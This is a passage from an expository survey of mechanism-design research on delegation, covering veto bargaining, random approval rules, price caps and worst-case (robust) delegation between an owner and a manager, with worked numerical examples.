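Lotteries can help when the conditions fail. Suppose the proposer's loss is linear and the density rises everywhere except in a small interval around 1/2, where it falls. If she offers only 1, agents just below 1/2 veto and those just above accept. She would prefer to give both groups 1/2, since the lower group is larger. But a sure offer of 1/2 would attract everyone between 1/4 and 3/4, including many who would otherwise accept 1.

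A lottery with the same average and a variance of 0.2 attracts only players with ideals between 0.45 and 0.55. If all its outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a proposer with a linear loss doesn't mind the risk. Kartik and colleagues give a real-world example of such an offer, in which a president nominates a judge with few written opinions and the Senate has to guess at the judge's ideology.

### When the principal holds the veto

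Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, give the veto to the principal and assume that the agent has the same preferences in every state. In their example, a committee (the agent) always prefers a higher policy, while the legislature (the principal) wants the policy to match a uniformly distributed state s. The legislature's loss is (a − s)² under policy a and 0.2 under the status quo. The committee's payoff is a under policy a and 0 under the status quo.

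A menu of guaranteed policies is useless because the committee would pick the highest one in every state. The legislature does better by randomly rejecting some high proposals. Under the best rule, it approves any proposal up to 0.394 and approves a higher proposal a, up to about 0.894, with probability 0.394/a. The committee expects 0.394 from each of these higher proposals, so it is willing to propose whichever suits the state. In the highest state, it proposes 0.894, which the legislature approves 44 per cent of the time. The legislature's expected loss is about 0.059, compared with 0.083 if it fixes the policy at 1/2.

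The legislature must be able to commit to the rule, because the rule requires it to reject some proposals that it would rather accept. The published version, Hu and Lei (2025), shows that such a rule is optimal if the principal is more risk-averse than the agent about options other than the status quo. If she is less risk-averse, she may prefer to randomise among those options, like the owner with a linear loss in the earlier single-decision example.

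### Several policies in one package

A veto over a whole package protects its holder less than a separate veto over each policy. Suppose there are two policies, the status quo is (0, 0), the proposer wants (1, 1), and the veto player's ideal point is uniformly distributed on the unit square. Both players have quadratic losses. With separate vetoes, full delegation is best for each policy, and the proposer loses 1/6 on each, or 1/3 in total.

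With one veto over the package, the virtual values are 3 in the interior, −1 per unit of length on the west and south edges, and 0 on the other two edges. Full delegation now fails the test. On the west edge, the veto player wants no change in the first policy but values a change in the second, so his utility is above 0. The proposer can lower it by demanding some change in the first policy in return.

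Suppose she offers every package with at least c of each policy, up to 1. The veto player rejects them all only if s₁ + s₂ is below c, and her loss is

1/3 − c² + 5c³/3 − c⁴/2.

The best minimum is c = 1/2, which reduces her loss to 25/96, or about 0.26. Linking the policies therefore helps a proposer even when she would give full discretion on each one separately.

This menu is not optimal either. Among veto players who want less than 1/2 of the first policy and more than 1/2 of the second, the weights balance at a minimum of 2/3 for the first policy. She would like to demand more of one policy from players who want a lot of the other. Kleiner recommends his method for such problems but solves none with several policies, and he lists bargaining over rich policies as future research.

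### Price caps and firms that shut down

Kleiner's other application has only one dimension. A monopolist knows its productivity s, and a regulator chooses how to limit the monopolist's output without paying or taxing it. The monopolist earns s·a + b(a) − C if it produces a > 0, where C is a fixed cost, and 0 if it shuts down. The regulator's payoff is this profit plus v(a), the weighted benefit to consumers.

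Since a firm has to lower its price to sell more, a price cap amounts to a minimum output, q, for any firm that stays open. It divides firms into three groups:

- firms with productivity below t₁ = (C − b(q))/q would make a loss at q, so they shut down;
- firms between t₁ and t₂ = −b′(q) would like to produce less than q, so they produce exactly q;
- firms above t₂ produce more than q anyway and choose their usual monopoly output.

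If both thresholds lie inside the range of possible productivities, the best q satisfies

∫ [s − t₂ + v′(q)] f(s) ds = (v(q)/q)·(t₂ − t₁)·f(t₁), with the integral running from t₁ to t₂.

The left side is the gain from extra output. Another unit from a firm in the middle group changes its profit by s − t₂, which is negative, and benefits consumers by v′(q). The right side is the loss from extra shutdowns. Raising q by a small amount raises t₁ by (t₂ − t₁)/q times that amount. The firms that close were making no profit, so the regulator loses only the consumer benefit v(q) from each.

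For example, suppose the price is 1 − a/2, the marginal cost is 1 − s and the fixed cost is 0.04. Profit is s·a − a²/2 − 0.04, and the regulator gives full weight to the consumers' gain, a²/4. If productivity s has density 2(1 − s), so that low values are common, the best minimum output is about 0.568, which corresponds to a price cap of 0.716.

| Productivity | Share of firms | Output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
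| Below 0.354 | 58% | 0 | – |
| 0.354 to 0.568 | 23% | 0.568 | 0.716 |
| Above 0.568 | 19% | s | 0.716 down to 0.500 |

Without regulation, 49 per cent of firms would shut down. The additional closures under the cap nearly cancel the gain from lower prices, so the cap raises the regulator's expected payoff by only about 1 per cent.

Amador and Bagwell studied this problem earlier in *Regulating a Monopolist With Uncertain Costs Without Transfers* (2022), comparing caps with other deterministic rules for output. Kleiner's Proposition 4 gives sufficient conditions for a cap to beat every incentive-compatible mechanism, including lotteries over output and shutdown. The cap of 0.716 meets these conditions.

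The larger class matters here because a fixed cost can make randomising attractive to the firm. In the example, a firm that always produces 0.1 pays the whole fixed cost for little output. If it instead produces 0.283 about 35 per cent of the time and otherwise shuts down, its average output is the same, but its expected profit is about 0.017 higher. The regulator's payoff also jumps when a firm closes, so Kleiner has to replace Φ with a bound that is exact both at shutdown and at the outputs that result from the cap.

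In this model the regulator knows the fixed cost. Kleiner leaves open the two-dimensional problem in which the firm privately knows both its fixed and its marginal cost.

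## When the principal does not know the agent's preferences or the distribution of states

The owner has so far known everything except the state, and her rules depend on that knowledge. For two independent uniform projects with β = 1/4, the best single ceiling on the total is 0.653, which gives her an average loss of 0.032. But if both states are 1, she wants a total of 1.5, gets 0.653 and loses 0.179. Separate caps of 1/2 give her a higher average loss, but her loss is at most 0.0625 in every state.

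An owner who doubts her assumptions may prefer the caps. Under the *worst-case* or *max-min* criterion, she lists all the cases she considers possible, finds the highest expected loss each rule could cause, and chooses the rule for which that loss is lowest. She need not expect the worst case to happen. She still uses whatever she knows, such as the distribution of states, to calculate the expected losses.

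A rule's worst case is the one an opponent would pick if he saw the rule and wanted to make the principal's loss as large as possible. To prove that a rule has the lowest worst-case loss, it is enough to find one case in which the principal would lose at least that much under any rule.

### A manager who treats all projects alike

Suppose the owner's ideal investments are independent and uniform between −1/4 and 3/4, as in the usual example with β = 1/4, but she doesn't know how much the manager wants to add to the projects, only that it is the same amount for both. She can still require the two investments to add up to 1/2, the average of her ideal total. She then loses 1/24 whatever his bias.

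The lowest worst-case loss the principal can achieve is 1/24, because the bias might be 1/2, and no rule, with or without lotteries, has a lower loss for that bias. If she knew that the bias was 1/4, she could use the curved set and lose only 0.0313, so not knowing the bias raises her loss by about a third.

In 2014, Frankel studied the case where the principal does not know the agent's preferences. McGovern and colleagues point out that the best rules in that work all link the decisions. These rules include budgets like this one, rankings, and quotas for decisions that arrive one after another. Under each rule, every agent the principal considers possible acts as if he shared her aims.

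A ranking works even if the owner doesn't know that the manager's losses are quadratic. Suppose she knows only that he adds up his payoffs from the two projects, values investment the same way in both, and gains more from extra investment in a project when its state is higher. If she fixes the two amounts and lets him assign them, any such manager gives the larger amount to the project with the higher state, and she loses 1/18 as before.

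The principal can't safely let the agent choose the amounts as well as assign them to projects. He may care a great deal about the amounts and hardly at all about which project gets which. Such an agent would pick the same two amounts from any given list in every state and use his information only to assign them. The best the principal can do with him is fix the amounts herself. Lotteries would only add to her loss, since he already sorts the projects as she wants.

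### Unknown trade-offs between projects

These rules fail if the manager has a favourite project. Suppose again that losses are quadratic and the bias is known to be 1/4, but that he may put any weights on the two projects. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) provides a general framework for such problems. The designer knows the distribution of some parts of the agent's private information but not others, and judges a mechanism by its worst performance over all joint distributions that fit what she knows. In one case, the principal knows the distribution of the state but not how the agent trades one decision off against another.

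With a ceiling of 0.653 on the total, a manager who cares only about the first project invests s₁ there and makes the whole cut in the second. The owner then loses 0.100 on average, which is more than the 0.0625 she would lose by giving him full discretion. With separate caps of 1/2, he invests as much as he wants in each project up to its cap, whatever his weights, and she loses 1/24 (about 0.042) on average.

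If the states are independent, no rule can improve on this figure in the worst case. Suppose the manager cares about the first project and only slightly about the second. What the owner does with the second project doesn't affect what he asks for in the first, so she faces an ordinary one-decision problem there and loses at least 1/48. Among the options that are equally good for him in the first project, he picks the one he likes best in the second. This is another one-decision problem, and s₁ contains no information about s₂, so she again loses at least 1/48. Lotteries don't help in either problem, because the state is uniform.

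### Knowing only what the agent likes best

Alonso and colleagues assume that the principal knows even less about the agent. She knows the distribution of states and the action the agent would choose if he were free. She doesn't know how he compares the other actions, except that he always gains by moving along a straight line towards his ideal. They also assume that in each state he makes the choice that is worst for her among those that such preferences allow.

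A permitted action is *visible* from the manager's ideal action if no other permitted action lies on the straight line between the two. The manager never chooses an action that isn't visible, because he prefers the permitted action that lies between it and his ideal. But he might choose any visible action, because he might tolerate moves along the line to that action and strongly dislike any departure from the line.

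Alonso and colleagues use this description to show that filling the gaps in a delegation set never raises the principal's worst-case loss. Suppose the owner permits investments of 0 and 1 in a single project, and the manager's ideal is 0.4. He might pick 1 even though 0 is closer to his ideal. If the owner also permits everything in between, he picks 0.4. Since 0.4 lies between 0 and 1, it can't be worse for her than both of them.

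The same holds in several dimensions. If the owner replaces a set by its convex hull, every action the manager can then choose is an average of actions he could choose before. Her payoff from an average is at least as high as her payoff from the worst of the actions averaged, so some convex set is always optimal. If the manager's ideal actions fill a convex region and her payoff is strictly quasi-concave (she strictly prefers any compromise between two actions to the worse of them), every optimal set is convex. Under these conditions, an inward bend like the one in the curved set for the uniform square is not optimal. The bend helps the owner in that case only because she knows which point on it the manager will pick.

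With one decision, the optimal set is an interval for any distribution of states. For a uniform state, the cap of 1 − 2β remains optimal, and the owner loses nothing from her ignorance, because a manager who wants to exceed the cap will choose the cap itself.

With two decisions, the manager's choice on one project may depend on the other. Suppose the principal caps each project at 1/2 and the manager's ideal is (0.8, 0.4). A manager who weighs the projects separately picks (0.5, 0.4), whatever his weights. But a manager whose tastes link the projects in some unknown way might pick any point on the edge where the first investment is 1/2, such as (0.5, −1). So separate caps, which are safe against unknown weights, are not safe when the manager's tastes may link the projects.

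When the owner knows the manager's preferences, a ceiling on a weighted sum of the decisions can be exactly optimal. When the owner does not, a manager whose ideal lies beyond the ceiling might choose any point on the budget line. Alonso and colleagues prove that if the manager's ideal actions fill a region of the plane with no straight edges, and the owner's payoff is strictly concave, the boundary of an optimal set has no straight stretch either, so a budget line is not optimal under these conditions.

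Fixing the total is even worse. The permitted actions then form a line, while the manager's ideals fill part of the plane. A straight path from any ideal off the line to a permitted action crosses no other permitted action, so he might choose the one that is worst for the owner in that state. She would be better off imposing any single action on the line. The same argument applies to any delegation set with fewer dimensions than the set of ideal actions. It also rules out Frankel's rankings, because with two projects a ranking permits just two points.

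Even payments would not help, because the manager might care so much about them that he always takes the action with the highest payment, whatever the state.

### All or nothing on the disk

Alonso and colleagues return to the disk of states to study a manager whose preferences the owner doesn't know. The owner wants to move in the same direction as the manager but only a fraction λ of the distance. If she knows his preferences, she should let him choose from a smaller disk, with a radius of 0.366 when λ = 1/2. If she doesn't, she should give him full discretion when λ is above 1/2 and none when it is below. At exactly 1/2, she loses the same amount with any disk around the centre.

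This follows from a short calculation. Let the delegation set be a disk of radius r, and let the manager's ideal be at distance ρ > r from the centre. He can see the near side of the disk as far round as the two points where his line of sight just touches the edge. Of the points he can see, these two are furthest from the owner's ideal. If he picks one of them, her loss is

½[λ²ρ² + (1 − 2λ)r²].

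When λ is below 1/2, this rises with r, so the principal should shrink the disk to a point. When λ is above 1/2, it falls with r, so she should expand the disk to cover every state.

Suppose λ = 1/2, the radius is 0.366 and the state is (1, 0). The owner wants (0.5, 0). A manager who minimizes ordinary distance picks (0.366, 0), which gives her a loss of 0.009. A manager with unknown preferences might pick (0.134, 0.341), which gives her a loss of 0.125. She limited only the distance, and he changed the direction, which they had seemed to agree on. Averaged over all states, her worst-case loss is 0.0625, compared with 0.0045 when she knows his preferences.

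For λ between 1/2 and 1, the principal permits actions further from the centre than any she would ever want. Not knowing the agent's preferences can therefore lead her to give him more discretion.

### When full discretion is best

An owner who restricts one decision risks losing the manager's cooperation on the others. Take the plant again, with the investment and the opening date both uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the owner cares equally about errors in each. She caps the investment at 1/2 but leaves the opening date free. When the cap binds, the manager can see every date, and in the worst case he picks the one furthest from the date they both prefer. Her average loss is then 1/6 under the cap, compared with only 1/32 under full discretion.

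In slides from September 2025, Alonso and colleagues give a condition under which no restriction of any kind is worthwhile. There are n₁ decisions on which the two sides disagree and n₂ on which they want the same thing. The states fill a cube with sides of length 1, and their density is at least γ everywhere. With quadratic losses, full discretion is the only optimal rule if

n₂/n₁ > 12/γ.

For uniform states γ is 1, so full discretion is best for the owner if there are more than twelve agreed decisions for every disputed one. If some states are only half as likely as under a uniform distribution, the condition requires more than twenty-four. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so full discretion may also be best at lower ratios.

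Under what political scientists call the "ally principle", principals give more discretion to agents who share their aims. The 2026 version of *Robust Delegation* describes its result as a form of this principle: enough agreement leads to full discretion, even on the disputed decisions. The owner put risk on an agreed decision when she knew the manager's preferences. If she doesn't know them, the agreed decisions give him more ways to hurt her, which is a reason to give him full discretion.

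Alonso and colleagues compare only deterministic delegation sets, so they don't show whether lotteries would help. But McGovern and colleagues note that convex sets remain optimal when the principal also doesn't know the distribution of states.

### One decision with an unknown distribution

Now suppose the owner knows the manager's preferences but not how likely each state is. There is one project, the state lies between 0 and 1, and the bias β is constant.

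Without lotteries, the principal minimizes her worst-case loss either by letting the manager choose freely or by fixing the action herself. If her delegation set contains an action between 0 and 1, the manager picks it in the state equal to that action, and she loses β²/2. If the set contains no such action but his choice still varies with the state, then in some state he picks an action above 1, which is even further from her ideal. If his choice never varies, the best fixed action is 1/2 − β, which gives her a loss of 1/8 in the most extreme states. *Delegation without Priors*, by McGovern and colleagues, measures loss by the full squared distance and gives the lowest worst-case loss as min{β², 1/4}. With halved losses, it is min{β²/2, 1/8}.

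For β up to 1/2, the cap of 1 − 2β has the same worst-case loss as full discretion. An owner who thinks the state is probably uniformly distributed can therefore use that cap without increasing the worst-case loss.

Lotteries can lower the principal's worst-case loss because different rules have their largest losses in different states. Let β be 1/2, so that full discretion and the best fixed action each have a worst-case loss of 0.125. Suppose she fixes the investment at −1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise caps it at 1/2. In state 0, her loss is 1/32 under the fixed action and 1/8 under the cap. In state 1, it is 9/32 under the fixed action and zero under the cap. Her expected loss is therefore 3/32, or about 0.094, in both states, and it is no higher in any other state.

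The best rule brings this down to 0.083. In general, the lowest worst-case loss with lotteries is

(β²/2)(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/β))².

Lotteries reduce the principal's loss by a third at β = 1/2, by about 5 per cent at β = 1/4, and by almost nothing at β = 0.1. They also let her use the manager's information at any bias below 1, whereas without them she ignores it once the bias exceeds 1/2.

To do better than β²/2, the owner has to prevent even the manager in state 0 from investing 0, the amount that manager prefers. At β = 1/2, she always permits a default investment of −0.092 and never permits anything between −0.092 and 0.092. If she allowed an investment slightly above the default, the manager in state 0 would choose it. Above this gap, she sometimes permits nothing and otherwise permits an interval whose ends she draws at random. *Delegation without Priors* proves that every optimal random delegation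 rule has this default and this gap, and that no other incentive-compatible mechanism has a lower worst-case loss.

The principal could run the rule as an approval process. She first randomly draws the smallest investment above the default that she might allow, and announces it. The manager then either accepts the default or applies to invest more. Approval also depends partly on chance. If his application succeeds, he may invest any amount in the interval. *Delegation without Priors* suggests that this may help explain why firms' investment is lumpy, with many very small projects, some large ones and few in between.

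Under the distribution used to prove the rule optimal, the average distance from any state up to 1 − β to the states above it is exactly β. By the usual condition for a cap, every cap in that range is then equally good, so the owner gains nothing by moving it.

The same rule is optimal when she knows only an upper limit on the bias, provided she sets β equal to that limit. If the range of states is very long compared with the bias, lotteries hardly help. McGovern and colleagues report that Vinicius Carrasco and Humberto Moreira found in 2013 that full discretion is optimal when the range is unbounded.

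### The three regions

McGovern and colleagues allow the bias to rise or fall with the state. When the manager wants to invest more than the owner in every state, their best mechanism has up to three regions:

- in the *accommodation* region, he gets his ideal action;
- in the region of *calibrated randomization*, each report leads to a different lottery;
- in the *pooling* region, all reports lead to the same lottery.

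All three appear in an example from *Delegation without Priors*. Let x, between 0 and 1, measure demand. The owner wants to invest x, but the manager wants to invest 1.5x + 0.1, so they disagree more when demand is high. Solving the equations for this case gives:

| Demand x | Manager's ideal | Average investment | Standard deviation | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.020 |
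| 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.036 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.016 |
| 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.036 |

Up to x = 1/3, the disagreement is small enough for the owner to let him choose the investment he wants. Between 1/3 and 0.6, she keeps the average investment below what he wants and uses increasing risk to stop him from exaggerating. As x rises, the average gets closer to her ideal by just enough to offset the extra risk, so her loss stays constant.

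At x = 0.6, the manager wants exactly what the owner would want at x = 1, so the two rank all lotteries the same way. If he doesn't want to exchange his lottery for the one meant for x = 1, then at x = 1 she would be at least as happy with his. She has no reason to offer a separate one, so she pools all the states above 0.6. The best fixed cap in this example is 0.7, with a worst-case loss of 0.045, compared with 0.036 for the mechanism.

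With a constant bias, the accommodation region disappears. If the bias is 1 or more, even the lowest manager wants at least as much investment as the owner ever does, so the owner fixes the amount.

McGovern and colleagues also consider a cautious manager, who wants to invest more than the owner when demand is low and less when it is high. The owner may then randomise the investment even at the level of demand where they agree on it. If she offered that investment without randomising, managers with somewhat higher or lower demand would choose it too, and she wants them to choose investments further from it.

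### When the owner knows the average state

A principal with a little more information can use a simpler rule. Jia assumes that the agent's bias is constant and that the principal knows the average state but nothing else about the distribution. If the average is above the bias, the best mechanism of any kind is a random cap, which the principal reveals before the agent chooses.

A random cap can't beat the best fixed one when the distribution is known, but here the opponent can tailor the distribution to a fixed cap. Let β be 1/4 and the average state 1/2. Against any cap of 1/2 or more, the opponent can make the state always 1/2, so the manager gets what he wants and the owner loses 1/32. Against a lower cap, the opponent can mix states at the cap with state 1, where the investment is far too small, and the owner again loses at least 1/32.

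If she draws the cap at random, no single distribution is the worst case for every cap. In this example, the best draw sets the cap at 3/4 half the time, at 1/4 about 7 per cent of the time, and somewhere in between the rest of the time.

| What the owner knows (β = 1/4) | Worst-case loss with best fixed cap | Worst-case loss with best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| The state is uniform | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
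| The average state is 1/2 | 0.0313 | 0.0270 |
| The state is between 0 and 1 | 0.0313 | 0.0297 |

Knowing the average helps her only if she randomises. Knowing it also removes the need for a gap. Any cap at or above 0 gives the manager his ideal decision in state 0, where she then loses β²/2. She has to protect herself against that state occurring every time if she knows nothing about the distribution, but not if she knows that the average is 1/2. If the average is below the bias, a random cap alone is not optimal, and she also needs a further lottery that doesn't affect the manager's incentives.

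### Several decisions with an unknown distribution

An owner with several projects may not know how their states vary together. McGovern and colleagues show that if each side's ideal action depends on the state in the same way in every project, the owner minimizes her worst-case loss by delegating each project separately. She applies the best one-decision mechanism to each project and ignores the reports on the others.

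The proof uses the case where the states are equal in all projects. Suppose a rule leads to investments a₁ and a₂ in two projects whose states are both s. The manager's and the owner's total losses are then each twice what they would expect in a single project from a coin toss between a₁ and a₂. So any rule for two projects works like a lottery rule for one, and the owner can't do better than twice her one-project result. Separate delegation achieves this total however the states vary together.

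With β = 1/4, the lowest worst-case loss for two projects is therefore 2 × 0.0297, or about 0.059.

The same argument applies when the owner knows that each state is uniform, but not how the two are related. If they are always equal, she loses at least 2 × 1/48 = 1/24 under any rule. Separate caps of 1/2 lose exactly 1/24 however the states are related, so they are optimal, and she needs no lotteries. Linking is useless here because she does not know the correlation. Lotteries become useful when she does not know the distribution of each state on its own. McGovern and colleagues cite a parallel 2017 result by Gabriel Carroll, which shows that a seller who knows the distribution of a buyer's taste for each good, but not how the tastes are related, should sell the goods separately.

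The result extends to projects that differ only in the labels of the states and in the scale and starting point of the actions. If the states are measured by the owner's ideals and the biases are constant, the result requires the biases to be equally large, though they may point in opposite directions. When this condition fails, linking may help, as Koessler and Martimort's example suggests. Its two projects depend on the same demand, so their states are perfectly correlated, but the owner still gains from linking them because the biases differ.

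The result doesn't cover the plant example either, where the owner and manager disagree only about the investment and the owner puts a weight of κ on the date. The coin toss that gives the owner her ideal investment works for every distribution of states, because the manager's incentives don't depend on how likely the states are. She loses at most κ/4 in any state. Separate delegation has a worst-case loss of 0.0297, so linking the date to the investment has a smaller worst-case loss whenever κ is below about 0.119.

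### Why the results point different ways

A linked rule requires the agent to compare decisions. This helps the principal only if she knows how he compares them and their states differ often enough for the comparison to be informative. Both conditions hold in Frankel's problems, because the agent treats all decisions alike and the principal knows the distribution of states. The first fails if she does not know how much weight he puts on each decision, and she cannot be sure of the second if she does not know how the states are correlated.

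The table shows the usual example with β = 1/4 when the owner is ignorant about one thing at a time. In the first row, she knows the distribution of her ideals and that the bias is positive and the same in both projects, but she doesn't know the size of the bias. In each row, no rule of any kind has a lower worst-case loss than the better of the two rules shown.

| What the owner doesn't know | Total fixed at 1/2 | Separate caps of 1/2 |
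|---|---|---|
| The size of the bias | 0.042 | 0.146 |
| The manager's weights on the projects | 0.146 | 0.042 |
| How the two states are related | 0.083 | 0.042 |

If total investment is fixed, a larger bias does no harm, but a manager with a favourite project can shift the whole cut to the other one. His weights on the projects don't matter if each project has its own cap, but a manager with a large bias will then always invest up to both caps.

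Alonso and colleagues drop the assumption that makes either rule safe, which is that the manager weighs errors project by project. Without it, any binding restriction may change all his decisions at once. A rule is then safe only to the extent that it leaves him compromises close to his ideal, which is why the rules they find allow a convex set of decisions and sometimes give him full discretion.

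An owner who uses lotteries to impose risk on the manager in place of a fee has to know how much he dislikes risk, but not how likely the states are. She can therefore still use risk to discipline him when only the distribution is unknown. Drawing the rule at random also protects her against an unfavourable distribution, since the opponent has to choose the distribution before the rule is drawn.
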